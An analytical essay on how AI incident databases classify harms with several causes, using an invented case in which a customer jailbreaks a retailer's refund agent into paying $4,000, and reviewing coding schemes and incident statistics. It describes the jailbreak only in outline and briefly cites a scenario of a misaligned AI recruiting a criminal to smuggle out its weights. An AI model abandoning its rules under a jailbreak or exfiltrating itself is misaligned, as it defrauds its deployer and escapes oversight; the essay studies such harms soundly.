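# Classifying AI harms that have several causes

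## What compound AI harms are and why categories overlap

A compound AI harm is a harm with two or more kinds of cause. For example, a person may set out to abuse an AI system, the system may behave in a way its makers did not want, and the company running it may have left out a safeguard because it rushed the launch to compete with a rival's product. Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The people who enter the incidents, usually called coders, sort them into categories so that others can count them and look for patterns. Sorting is easy when an incident has one cause but hard when it has several, largely because the categories overlap.

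Climate scientists use the word "compound" in much the same way. *A typology of compound weather and climate events* covers disasters in which several drivers or hazards combine. One type is the "preconditioned" event, where an existing condition makes a later hazard worse, such as when heavy rain falls on ground that is already soaked.

In an invented example, an online retailer sees a rival launch an AI agent that handles refund requests by chat, and moves up the launch of its own agent to match. To meet the earlier date, its staff skip adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find out how it breaks. They also set no cap on refunds, though the agent has an instruction to refund only what a customer has paid. A few weeks after the launch, a customer who bought a $40 kettle uses a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to defeat a system's rules, to request $4,000, and the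 agent pays it.

Four kinds of cause contributed to that loss. In the definitions below, the developer is whoever built the system, and the deployer is whoever put it to use, in this case the retailer.

| Kind of cause | Definition | In the refund-agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Use of an AI system by a person to bring about a harmful result | The customer writes a jailbreak to get money the retailer does not owe |
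| Malfunction | Behaviour of an AI system that its developer or deployer did not intend, including misaligned behaviour (pursuit of aims its makers did not want) | The agent drops its refund rule and pays $4,000 |
| Deployment context | The permissions, safeguards, oversight and setting in which a system runs | The agent runs with no refund cap and without prior adversarial testing |
| Competitive pressure | Rivalry between firms or states that leads them to accept more risk | The retailer launches early to match its rival |

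### Why one event fits several categories

Each term in the table describes a different aspect of an incident. "Misuse" refers to what a person meant to do. "Malfunction" refers to what a system did, compared with what its developer or deployer wanted. "Competitive pressure" refers to a condition affecting the people who made the decisions, and "deployment context" to the arrangements around the system when it ran. We can't tell from the customer's intent whether the agent broke its rules, or from either fact why the retailer was in a hurry. Several terms can apply to one incident, just as one car can be red, diesel and second-hand.

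The refund agent malfunctioned, even though it did what the customer told it to do, because the table defines malfunction by the developer's and deployer's intentions. The agent had a rule and stopped following it, against the retailer's wishes. Misuse doesn't require a failure by the system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the user supplies the harmful aim and the system may follow instructions perfectly. For example, a fraudster who gets a fake receipt from an image generator that has no rule against making them has committed only misuse.

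Sienicki and Sienicki treat misuse and misalignment as distinct mechanisms that can occur together. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a starker mixture, in which a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a separate group for risks that arise between people and AI systems and fit neither "misuse" nor "unintended behavior" neatly.

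The term "compound" is meaningful only if coders count a condition as a cause when it made the harm more likely or worse, and leave it out when it was merely present. Otherwise every AI harm could count as compound, because every system runs somewhere under some set of permissions. The refund agent, for example, ran on the retailer's own website under the retailer's logo. Those facts are part of the deployment context, but they aren't causes because they didn't make the harm more likely or worse.

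It is harder to say how common compound harms are. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) expect most real-world AI risks to combine several factors, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which don't fit neatly into a single category. But that analysis covers risks people have described, so it doesn't show how often compound harms occur. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists weak age checks, recommendation systems tuned for engagement, persuasive chatbot design and missing crisis procedures as factors that can jointly lead to severe harm.

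### Four ways in which causes combine

A coder can know that several causes were present without knowing how they combined. Lawyers have dealt with this problem for much longer than anyone in AI, and their distinctions apply fairly well to AI harms.

In the most ordinary cases, the causes are jointly necessary, meaning that each was needed and together they were enough to produce the harm. The customer's prompt and the agent's weakness to such prompts are an example, because the retailer would have kept its money if either had been absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes these as the ordinary cases of Anglo-American law, in which courts commonly hold each wrongdoer fully liable however many others contributed. Courts usually apply the "but-for" test, a form of counterfactual test under which an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without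 it. Both the prompt and the weakness count as causes under this test.

One cause can also produce another. The rival's launch led the retailer's managers to bring the date forward, which led their staff to skip the tests and leave out the cap, but the launch itself took no money from anybody. Sienicki and Sienicki write that competitive pressure seldom starts an event by itself and often works through other mechanisms, such as evaluation, safety margins and the timing of deployment. They also distinguish propagation, where one failure leads to the next, from a common cause, where two failures share an origin and neither leads to the other. The skipped tests and the missing cap had a common cause, the hurry to meet the earlier date, and fixing one would have left the other in place.

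Links of this kind need evidence. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the views of 272 specialists, expects market forces to push firms into releasing models even when they know internally that serious harm is probable. That forecast is about firms in general, and Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that competition does not always reduce safety. A coder who knows only that the retailer had a rival has not shown that the rival changed anything, but a message from a manager moving the launch date would show it.

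Some causes make another cause worse. With a cap of $100, the same jailbreak would have cost the retailer $100, even though the missing cap did not prompt the customer to cheat or make the agent easy to fool. Grey and Segerie call a similar idea at a larger scale "risk amplifiers", and they include competitive pressure among them rather than treating it as a separate category beside misuse and misalignment.

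Whether a cause is necessary or only aggravating depends on how coders describe the harm. The missing cap was necessary if they describe the harm as "a loss of $4,000", but it only made the harm bigger if they describe it as "an improper refund". Coders who have not agreed on the wording will disagree about the causes without noticing why.

Aggravation also makes it harder to estimate risks one at a time. The expected total loss always equals the sum of the expected losses of the parts, E[ΣLᵢ] = ΣE[Lᵢ], even when the parts depend on one another. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this identity but warn that interaction changes the losses being added. Suppose ten jailbreaks succeed in a year. They cost at most $1,000 with a $100 cap on each, but $40,000 with no cap, at the rate of the invented case, so an estimate of jailbreak losses from a capped agent doesn't apply to an uncapped one.

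Finally, two causes may each be sufficient to produce the harm alone, which philosophers and lawyers call overdetermination. Suppose the agent in the refund incident had also misread the returns policy, so that it would have paid $4,000 to anyone who asked. Removing only the jailbreak or only the misreading would not have prevented the loss. Under the but-for test, neither would count as a cause, which is absurd because together they account for the whole loss. Courts do not accept this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they universally impose liability when two culpable people each did enough to cause the harm alone. They treat pre-emption differently. If one sufficient cause acted first and stopped the other from operating, only the first counts. A coder who relies on the but-for test alone will therefore miss causes when an incident had more than one sufficient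 cause.

### How the idea developed

In the late 2010s, writers on AI risk commonly divided it into misuse and accidents, in which systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both views tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, which is either the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong. Someone who sees misuse thinks about a malicious individual's motives and access, while someone who sees an accident thinks about making an engineer more careful or competent. Both remedies change one agent, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe held that in many situations this would leave the risk about the same, because the incentives would push the next person to act the same way. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

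They called this the structural perspective, and it has two parts. The first is how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example is the First World War. On a prominent reading, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, so the railways helped to widen the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. The second is how existing incentives shape what people do with AI, including in cases that look like plain accidents. Before the fatal Uber self-driving crash of 2018, for example, engineers had disabled an emergency brake partly because they feared looking bad beside competitors.

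The refund-agent incident supports part of this argument and contradicts another part. A coder who looked only at the last step would record a dishonest customer as the cause and miss the launch date. But changing one agent's behavior would have reduced the risk, since one employee could have prevented nearly all of the loss by setting one cap. Competitive pressure explains why nobody set the cap, but it doesn't show that nobody could have.

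The difference matters because later writers have defined "structural" in ways that conflict in this case. Shah and colleagues reserve the term "structural risks" for harms that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. By that definition, the refund-agent incident is not structural, although competition contributed to it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, including misuse and accidents. The second usage is better for recording causes because it lets a coder note competitive pressure without having to show that it was irresistible.

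The AI researcher David Krueger criticized the older pair of terms more bluntly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), but his complaint applies to small incidents too. He argued that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable and absolves the people who built and deployed the system, while "misuse" makes it sound like the work of a villain. He expected something between the two, with somewhat selfish people deploying systems negligently and accepting a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He later added that he objected mainly to using the words as a dichotomy.

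Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that for a deployed product the word "accident" seemed to him to ascribe blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and blame Boeing for them. "Structural", however, sounded to him as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only take more care, when incentives will keep pushing them to take less. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, noted that the official inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. He agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy, but defended a distinction between what a system's designers intended and what they never wanted.

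Nobody in the exchange tested what readers take "accident" to mean, and the meaning probably varies by field. Coders can avoid the question by recording what happened separately from who was at fault. One commenter mentioned that some car insurers write "collision" for this reason. "Malfunction" can serve the same purpose for AI, because the refund agent malfunctioned whether or not the retailer was negligent. Neither of the older words covers the retailer's decision to skip the tests to save time. That decision belongs somewhere among the grades of fault that lawyers put between intent and pure accident, which a commenter on the *Clarifications* post listed as a known side effect, recklessness and negligence.

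### Why broad categories are still worth having

Despite all this, few people have given up broad categories. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort risks into three categories: misuse, where people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm; malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. They state that these categories can overlap and do not cover every risk, but keep them as a structured way to analyse different mechanisms of harm.

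The chapter on systemic risks deals with labour markets and human autonomy. Competitive pressure to put speed ahead of risk management appears elsewhere, among the institutional obstacles to managing risk. A coder who applied the three categories to the refund-agent incident would therefore mark misuse and malfunction, but would have no category for the competitive pressure from the rival.

The best reason to keep the categories is that they point to different remedies. Shah and colleagues drew up their four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) on that basis, and they say that this "is not a categorization". For misuse, they propose restricting access, monitoring, and training models to refuse harmful requests. For mistakes, where there is no adversary, they recommend ordinary safety engineering such as testing and staged deployment. They think structural risks often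 call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer can do little to supply. For a mixed case, they advise starting with measures from each of the areas involved. The retailer would then watch for jailbreaks, test the agent against them and set a cap, but these measures would not settle what happens the next time a rival moves first.

That advice works only if somebody has recorded the mixture. Rob Bensinger, replying to Byrnes in the comments under Krueger's post, suggested classifying harms that are both misuse and accident as accidents, because a would-be dictator who cannot control an AI system gets the same catastrophe whatever the plan was. That reasoning suits his example but not the refund-agent incident, where the customer got exactly what they wanted and filing the loss as an accident would hide the fraud. Other single-label rules are also in use. Under the codebook in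 *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), for example, coders give each incident one "layer" of impact, the first at which harm occurred.

Remedies for different causes can also work against each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want to cause harm. They discuss hypothetical systems far more capable than a refund agent, and they hold that the tradeoff is not inevitable. But a small version of the problem could arise if the retailer recorded only a malfunction and had the agent retrained to follow instructions more faithfully, without specifying whose instructions. The next customer with a crafted prompt might then find the agent easier to defraud.

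## What is lost when each harm gets one category

Anyone who enters the refund-agent incident in a database will probably have to give it one category. Several large projects use single-label coding, in which each incident gets exactly one value in a category field. A coder who sees four kinds of cause can therefore record only one of them, and projects have different rules for choosing which.

### Rules for choosing one value

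In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of incidents involving children, coders recorded only the most proximal failure, meaning the technical, organisational or human mechanism most directly involved in the harm, even when a report described several. On a strict reading, the refund case is a technical failure, because the agent dropped its rule after the customer sent the prompt and just before the money left. A coder who regards the agent as the customer's tool would go back one step, to the prompt, and choose malicious use.

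*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) uses the main cause instead. The repository, based at MIT, collects descriptions of AI risks from published documents. Its causal taxonomy sorts each risk by entity (whether the source presents AI, a human or something else as the main cause), intent (whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (before or after deployment). For the refund agent, "AI" fits because the agent made the payment, but "human" also fits because the definition of a human cause includes improper use of an AI system. Intent is also unclear, because the customer expected to receive the $4,000, the retailer did not expect to pay it, and the definition does not specify whose goal counts.

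Slattery and colleagues designed these fields for risks described in documents, and they coded each risk as its source presented it. That approach suits a literature review, but with news reports the label can depend on how the headline is worded. "Chatbot gives away $4,000" suggests an AI cause and "Fraudster tricks online shop" suggests a human one, though both would accurately describe the same incident.

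*Whose Risks Count?* compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its first-layer rule uses three layers: the system's own capabilities, its interaction with people, and the wider systems around it, such as labour markets. The refund-agent incident belongs under human interaction, because that layer's definition includes exploitation by a user. This classification is somewhat uncertain, because another instruction describes the layer as a working system turned against someone, and the refund agent had stopped working properly.

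Coders using the same codebook must also choose one of 24 risk types, applying tie-break rules in order. The first rule assigns deliberate harm by a person to the types for malicious use, so the incident counts as fraud, even though the definition of another type, attacks on AI systems, mentions jailbreaks by name. This choice affects the results because the study groups attacks on AI systems with "system failures" and leaves fraud out of that group. Its headline finding is that company filings disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures.

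Some schemes offer "Other" for cases that could fit both categories. Slattery and colleagues use it when the main entity is ambiguous, and when an outcome may be both intentional and unintentional. The refund agent would fit "Other" in both fields. However, they also use it when a source doesn't specify the intent, so an incident with two well-documented intentions would get the same label as one whose intent is unknown.

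| Rule | Scheme | A defensible value for the refund agent | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most proximal failure | *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Robustness failure | Malicious use |
| Main cause, entity | Slattery and colleagues | AI | Human, or other |
| Main cause, intent | Slattery and colleagues | Intentional | Unintentional, or other |
| First layer of harm | *Whose Risks Count?* | Human interaction | Capability |
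| One risk type, with ordered tie-breaks | *Whose Risks Count?* | Fraud | Attack on an AI system |

None of these values refers to the missing cap, the skipped tests or the rival's launch.

### The study of 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* is a useful example of a single-label rule because its researchers explain what they left out. They collected 1,331 publicly reported events in which AI was materially involved and someone under 18 suffered harm or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, 141 from a repository called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. After a pilot, two team members coded each incident independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. They gave each incident up to two harm codes, one for the child and one for the wider population, but only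 one failure mode.

The failure modes fall into four families:

| Family | Incidents | Share | Largest failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and organisational | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398), governance or regulatory noncompliance (227), overreliance or misleading human-like design (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Technical | 196 | 15% | Robustness failure (128), hallucination (47) |
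| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Privacy leakage (nearly all) |

"Violation of contextual norms" means deploying a system in a setting where it breaks expectations about safety or age-appropriateness. The study's example is My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its app in 2023 and that discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers conclude that harm to children occurs mostly alongside failures of deployment, governance and use, and less often with defects in the model.

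To check the coding, the researchers compared the two coders' labels on 150 randomly chosen incidents before the coders had discussed them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between coders on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. By convention, firm conclusions require at least 0.80, and 0.67 is about the lowest value that supports even tentative ones, so the researchers call every finding that relies on failure modes provisional.

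The coders disagreed most about whether a failure broke contextual norms or governance rules, and about whether a use was improper or malicious. The two categories in each pair belong to the same family, so the four family totals may be more reliable than the agreement figure of 0.67 suggests, although the study gives no such figure for families. The ranking of individual modes is less reliable, because moving 86 of the 398 norm violations to governance would make governance the most common failure mode in the study.

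Two of the study's worked cases show what happens to causes that are not chosen as the category. In the first, from 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nude images of female classmates from ordinary photographs, and the images spread through messaging groups. The researchers list malicious use as the primary failure mode and the availability of an image tool with no restriction on depicting identifiable minors as a contributing failure. Their proposed remedies, consent checks and limits on what the tool will generate, address the contributing failure because the girls in the pictures had never used the app.

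In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The study classifies the primary failure mode as a robustness failure and lists the lack of a human confirmation step before an armed response as a contributing failure. The researchers call the model's error "ordinary" and attribute the severity of the incident to the escalation procedure around it. Yet their totals count the incident under the technical family and not the deployment family. The researchers state that contributing failures "are noted here but are not counted".

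### The MIT labels in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database publishes labels from the MIT taxonomies for part of its collection. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how he produced them: a language model reads every report on an incident, summarises it, and assigns the causal values along with one of seven risk domains and a narrower subdomain. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gave these totals for 988 incidents in late July 2026:

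| Field | Totals |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Intentional 416, unintentional 560, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

The 988 labelled incidents are only part of the database. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, puts the highest incident number at 1618 by the end of July, so the labels cover roughly three-fifths of the incidents, and they seem to lean towards older ones. MIT's own tracker covers more. An earlier overview on the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 426 incidents, or 35%, in the domain of malicious actors, which implies a total of about 1,200. The same domain holds 29% of the 988. The overview classed 51% of incidents as intentional, compared with 42% of the 988, and in November 2026 the MIT AI Risk Repository still gave the share as about half. The repository now shows its labels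 in interactive charts, so the 988 are easier to calculate with, but quoting them as the current picture would understate deliberate harm.

Surprisingly few incidents, about 1%, are coded "Other" for entity or for intent. When Slattery and colleagues coded risks from documents, they used "Other" for 20% of risks on entity and 31% on intent. Part of the difference must come from the material, since news reports usually describe identifiable people doing identifiable things, while documents about risk may describe a danger in general terms. Language models may also tend to choose a definite category when they classify something. Either way, not many compound harms in this database are coded "Other".

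### Bias towards the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's worry about focusing on the last step should apply to any rule that favours the proximal cause. The child-incident study is a partial test of this, and its result is somewhat reassuring. Misuse and technical failures make up only 37% of its incidents, while deployment and organisational failures make up 59%. The coders could treat an organisational failure as the closest cause because their list of failure modes included several organisational ones. A scheme that offered only "misuse" and "malfunction" would have forced those 779 incidents into one or the other, so the list of categories matters as much as the rule.

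The bias can still be strong within a single incident, as the Baltimore case shows. The detector's error started the chain, and the missing check came after it. If "proximal" means closest in time to the harm, the missing check fits better. The coders seem to have read "most directly implicated" differently, perhaps because people see an error as a cause more easily than they see an absence as one. The same habit would make coders less likely to choose the refund agent's missing cap as the cause.

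The MIT timing field is a clearer example. Pre-deployment risks, as Slattery and colleagues define them, include weaknesses that come from coding errors made before release. They make up 13% of the risks in the repository, but only 2% of the 988 incidents are classified as pre-deployment. Most incidents occur only when somebody uses a system, so a coder who dates the incident by its harm will nearly always choose "after deployment". The refund agent would get that value even though the retailer's staff skipped the tests before the launch. Because 97% of incidents have the same value, a reader can learn very little from the field about when the causes arose.

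### Background causes that drop out

Very few incidents get the MIT label for competition. The AI Incident Database lists the five largest of the seven risk domains: malicious actors (283 incidents), system safety and failures (261), discrimination and toxicity (219), misinformation (109), and privacy and security (76). These add up to 948, which leaves at most 40 incidents, or 4%, for the other two domains. Those two domains contain eight subdomains, including "Competitive dynamics".

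Fewer than 4% of the incidents were labeled "competitive dynamics", but competition may have contributed to more. The other categories mostly describe a harm or the way it came about, such as fraud, false information or a system that fails at its task. A race to release a product causes harm through events of those kinds, so a single-label scheme forces a choice between "competitive dynamics" and its effects. The refund-agent incident would be classified as fraud. "Competitive dynamics" might not even apply to it, since the MIT definition covers competition among AI developers and state-like actors, and the retailer only deployed the agent.

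Still, the rule may not fully explain the low count. Reporters seldom see the message in which a manager moves a launch date, and a coder who works from news reports can't record a pressure that nobody reported. If missing evidence is the cause, letting coders assign more labels wouldn't raise the count much. The figures from Slattery and colleagues suggest that the way of counting matters too. Competitive dynamics accounts for 1% of the individual risks in their repository, yet 21% of the documents they reviewed discuss it. The second figure is bound to be higher because a document usually covers many risks, but someone who saw only the 1% might think that hardly anybody had raised the subject.

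Weak oversight nearly drops out of the child-incident study in a similar way. The three largest modes in the deployment family account for 771 of its 779 incidents, so "Inadequate oversight", which is in the same family, can be the primary failure mode in at most 8 of the study's 1,331 incidents. The Baltimore case can't be one of them, although the researchers thought the missing human check made it serious. Missing evidence is a weaker explanation for the low count here, because in at least that case the researchers had evidence of weak oversight and recorded it.

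The first-layer rule in *Whose Risks Count?* also undercounts wider effects. Its coders, two language models, choose the systemic layer only for a harm that exists in aggregate, so an incident that directly hurts one person and also weakens public trust counts at an earlier layer. The paper reports 1,107 incidents at the capability layer, 472 at human interaction and 315 at the systemic layer. This problem does not seem to affect the study's main result, that companies almost never disclose the risk types behind harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Only 61% of those harms are at the systemic layer, but the undisclosed share is close to 100% at every layer.

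### Causes that occur together

When a field allows only one label per incident, nobody can count how often two causes in that field occur together. A second field sometimes helps. In the MIT labels, 416 of the 988 incidents are intentional, but only 289 (281 human and 8 other) have a main cause other than AI. Even if all 289 were intentional, the other 127 intentional incidents would have AI as their main cause. So at least 127 incidents, or 13%, are labeled both "AI" and "intentional". The true number could be much higher, because some of the human-caused incidents were probably unintentional.

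A few of these incidents may involve a system that pursued some aim of its own. In others, given the definitions, the coder likely took the intent from a person and the act from the system, as a coder might with the refund agent.

The 127 are only candidates for compound harms until someone checks them, which anyone can do because the database lets users search by both fields.

Recording only one category per harm hides overlapping causes, which can lead to bad advice. The child-incident study has 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation. Their most common primary failure modes are violation of contextual norms (138), malicious use (100) and governance noncompliance (78), and the researchers infer that controls on misuse alone "would miss most of them". That doesn't follow, because an incident whose primary failure is a breach of contextual norms may also involve a malicious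 user, and a control on misuse could have stopped it. The counts establish only that malicious use played a part in at least 100 of the 447. The recommendation to use several kinds of control may well be right, and the Almendralejo case supports it, but these totals can't show how many incidents each control would affect.

*Whose Risks Count?* checks whether the companies involved in each AI incident disclosed its single assigned risk type in their filings. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the companies disclosed that type neither before the incident nor in their next filing. That share would shrink if an incident could have several types and a filing that mentioned any of them counted as a match. In a much looser check, which counted disclosure of any AI harm as a match, 26% of incidents still had none. Extra labels could therefore lower the 50% figure, but not below 26%. The finding that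 companies leave out many kinds of harm still holds, though the size of the gap depends partly on allowing only one type per incident.

### Trends that come from the rule

A rule for choosing one category per incident can create a trend in the count for a cause even when that cause contributes to as many incidents as before. Suppose a database receives 100 incidents every year, and weak robustness contributes to 60 of them. In the first year, 10 of those 60 also involve fraud. A few years later, 40 do. If coders file every incident with both causes under fraud, the count for weak robustness falls from 50 to 20. A developer who saw only these counts might conclude that robustness was improving.

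According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents classified as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. So did the shares with an intentional cause and with a human cause. The share classified as lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. Each incident has one subdomain, so the subdomain shares must add up to 100%, and a large rise in one pushes the others down.

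But the rule probably isn't the main reason. The repository also reports that systems for generating video, voices or images have grown dramatically since 2022 and now account for around half of reported incidents. A fraudster who makes a fake video of a celebrity usually has a system that works properly, so the fraud label doesn't displace a robustness failure. This suggests that the incidents people report have really changed, though the world may not have changed as much. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use causes harm.

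Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out in a comparison. This is a good argument for many biases in incident data, but it works less well for a single-label rule, whose effect can grow even when the rule stays the same. In the invented example, the coders applied the same rule every year, and the error grew because more incidents had two causes. A database's maintainers could measure the effect by taking random samples from 2021 and 2025, giving each incident every label that applies, and checking whether robustness still declines.

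In the child-incident study, violation of contextual norms becomes the most prominent failure mode in the later years and peaks in 2024 and 2025. The study's coders disagreed most about whether an incident broke a norm or a rule. If they gradually changed what they counted as each, perhaps because governments had written more rules, incidents could move between the two categories without any change in how companies deploy AI. The study doesn't report agreement by year, so readers can't tell how large this effect is.

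### The case for one category

The most practical reason for giving each incident a single label is that the totals add up. The four families in the child-incident study sum to 1,331, so a reader can treat 22% as a share of the whole and draw a pie chart. No incident appears twice, so a regulator can also see how many events took place. With several labels per incident, the category totals can exceed the number of incidents, and careless readers will still add them together.

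The category counts add up to the total because each incident gets only one category, so the sum doesn't show that the causes were separate. The figure of 196 technical failures counts the incidents in which coders judged a technical failure to be the closest cause. Readers tend to want the number of incidents that involved a technical failure at all, and 196 is only a minimum for that.

Single labels are also simpler to assign. With four kinds of cause, a single-label coder makes one choice, while a multi-label coder makes four yes-or-no judgements and can choose any of 15 combinations. Simplicity matters a lot to projects that process thousands of reports, and Mylius gives scale as his main reason for automating the work. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test that required models to choose one category in each taxonomy, and suggests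 scoring the relevance of every category as future work.

Requiring a single category may not make coding more reliable. Two coders may agree that an incident involved both malicious use and a missing restriction, but choose different labels because each has to drop one. This may explain some of the disagreement behind the 0.67. Ordered tie-breaks seem to help. *Whose Risks Count?* uses them for risk type, and its two coders reached agreement of 0.88 to 0.90 on that field, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 on the impact layer. However, both coders were models from the same company, and a tie-break only ensures that coders drop the same cause.

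The best argument for a fixed scheme is comparability. Mylius points out that recoding old datasets under one taxonomy lets researchers combine collections that were previously incompatible. *Whose Risks Count?* could compare 9,001 incidents with 18,229 company filings only because the same 24 risk types applied to both. Shared categories with shared definitions make this possible, and a scheme can have those while still letting an incident belong to more than one category. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, allows several domain tags for each incident but only one causal tag. Giving each incident one label also does not guarantee comparability when the rules for choosing the label differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the available categories overlap and serve different purposes, so reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.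 The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies.

A scheme can also keep one value per field and lose less information by having more fields. Besides risk type and layer, *Whose Risks Count?* records whether the harm came from misuse and by whom, and whether a person stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. For the refund agent, a coder would enter fraud, misuse by a user, and no human in the loop. That record keeps the customer's dishonesty and part of the retailer's negligence, but has no field for the rival's launch. Because each harm has one value per field, the counts in each field still add up to the total number of harms.

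## Setting the bounds of an incident and tracing its causal chain

Before coders can list the causes of a harm, they have to decide which events belong to it. Suppose the customer who bought the kettle posts the jailbreak on a forum, and nine other customers use it over the next week to get $4,000 each. An editor could record this as one incident with a loss of $40,000, as ten incidents with a loss of $4,000 each, or as ten frauds and a separate careless launch. In the last case, every record has a single kind of cause, so a search of the database for compound harms will miss them.

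### One incident or several

The editors of the AI Incident Database have often had to choose whether to record related harms as one incident or several. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which an editor could enter as one event or as a separate incident for each family. Authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident has no definite start because it is unclear when officials began to use the faulty parts of the algorithm. It also has no definite end, because many children went into foster care and their families were deeply harmed.

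An incident record can hide causes whether it covers one family's case or the whole scandal. A record of one case will probably mention the accusation but leave out earlier decisions about the algorithm. A record of the whole scandal can include those decisions, but it groups together families whose cases may have gone wrong for different reasons. For some harms, an editor can only record the effect on society as a whole. For example, the database has an entry on claims that YouTube's recommendation system showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result, but it isn't clear that any single viewer was harmed.

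Where one incident ends and another begins often depends on the available reports. The database has separate entries for crashes and errors involving the same Tesla systems, and their causes differ. One car braked suddenly in a tunnel, while another misidentified the moon as a yellow traffic light. But many reports lack the technical detail needed to distinguish one crash from another, and a single entry covers a US regulator's investigation prompted by more than a dozen fatal accidents. Russian disinformation raises the same difficulty. The editors gave a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, its own entry because it had enough coverage. They recorded other operations as long-running campaigns, in part because journalists had already combined the pieces into one story.

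For repeated harms, the database's editors proposed the "variant", an incident that has the same causative factors and AI systems as a known one and similar harms. The nine copycat refunds would be variants of the first. This category suits compound harms because it groups events by their whole set of causes. It is also slightly circular, since a coder has to know the causes before deciding whether two events are one incident. The coder can resolve this by drawing a provisional boundary, tracing the causes and then redrawing the boundary. If the coder found that one of the ten customers got the money because an employee approved it by hand, that payment would need its own record.

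*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists these questions as unsettled: when an incident begins and ends, whether repeats count once or many times, and how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments. The question about deployments matters especially for compound harms. Suppose three retailers build refund agents on the same model and the same jailbreak works on all of them, but only one retailer caps refunds. The three losses share a malfunction but differ in deployment context, so a merged record would have to state both that there was a cap and that there wasn't. Three linked records would avoid this contradiction. In general, editors should record events separately when their sets of causes differ, but should never divide one harm into separate records for each kind of cause.

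### Building a timeline

After setting a provisional boundary, the coder puts the events in order. Companies enter a start date, an end date and a detection date on the European Commission's reporting form, but *Open Problems* points out that the form doesn't formally define them. The end date of the refund incident could be when the money leaves, when the retailer sets a cap or when the retailer gets the money back. Coders can avoid the problem by dating each event separately and marking each date as known, estimated or unknown.

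The timeline below assumes that the retailer kept unusually good files. Day 0 is the launch.

| Day | Entry | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −42 | A rival launches a refund agent | Event | Press release |
| −40 | A manager moves the retailer's launch forward, naming the rival | Event | Message to staff |
| −21 | Staff drop adversarial testing from the plan | Omission | Old and new project plans |
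| 0 | The agent goes live | Event | Release log |
| 0 to 25 | The agent has no refund cap | Standing condition | Settings file |
| 0 to 25 | The agent is vulnerable to the jailbreak | Standing condition | Later replay of the chat |
| 24 | The customer sends the jailbreak and the agent pays $4,000 | Event | Chat and payment logs |

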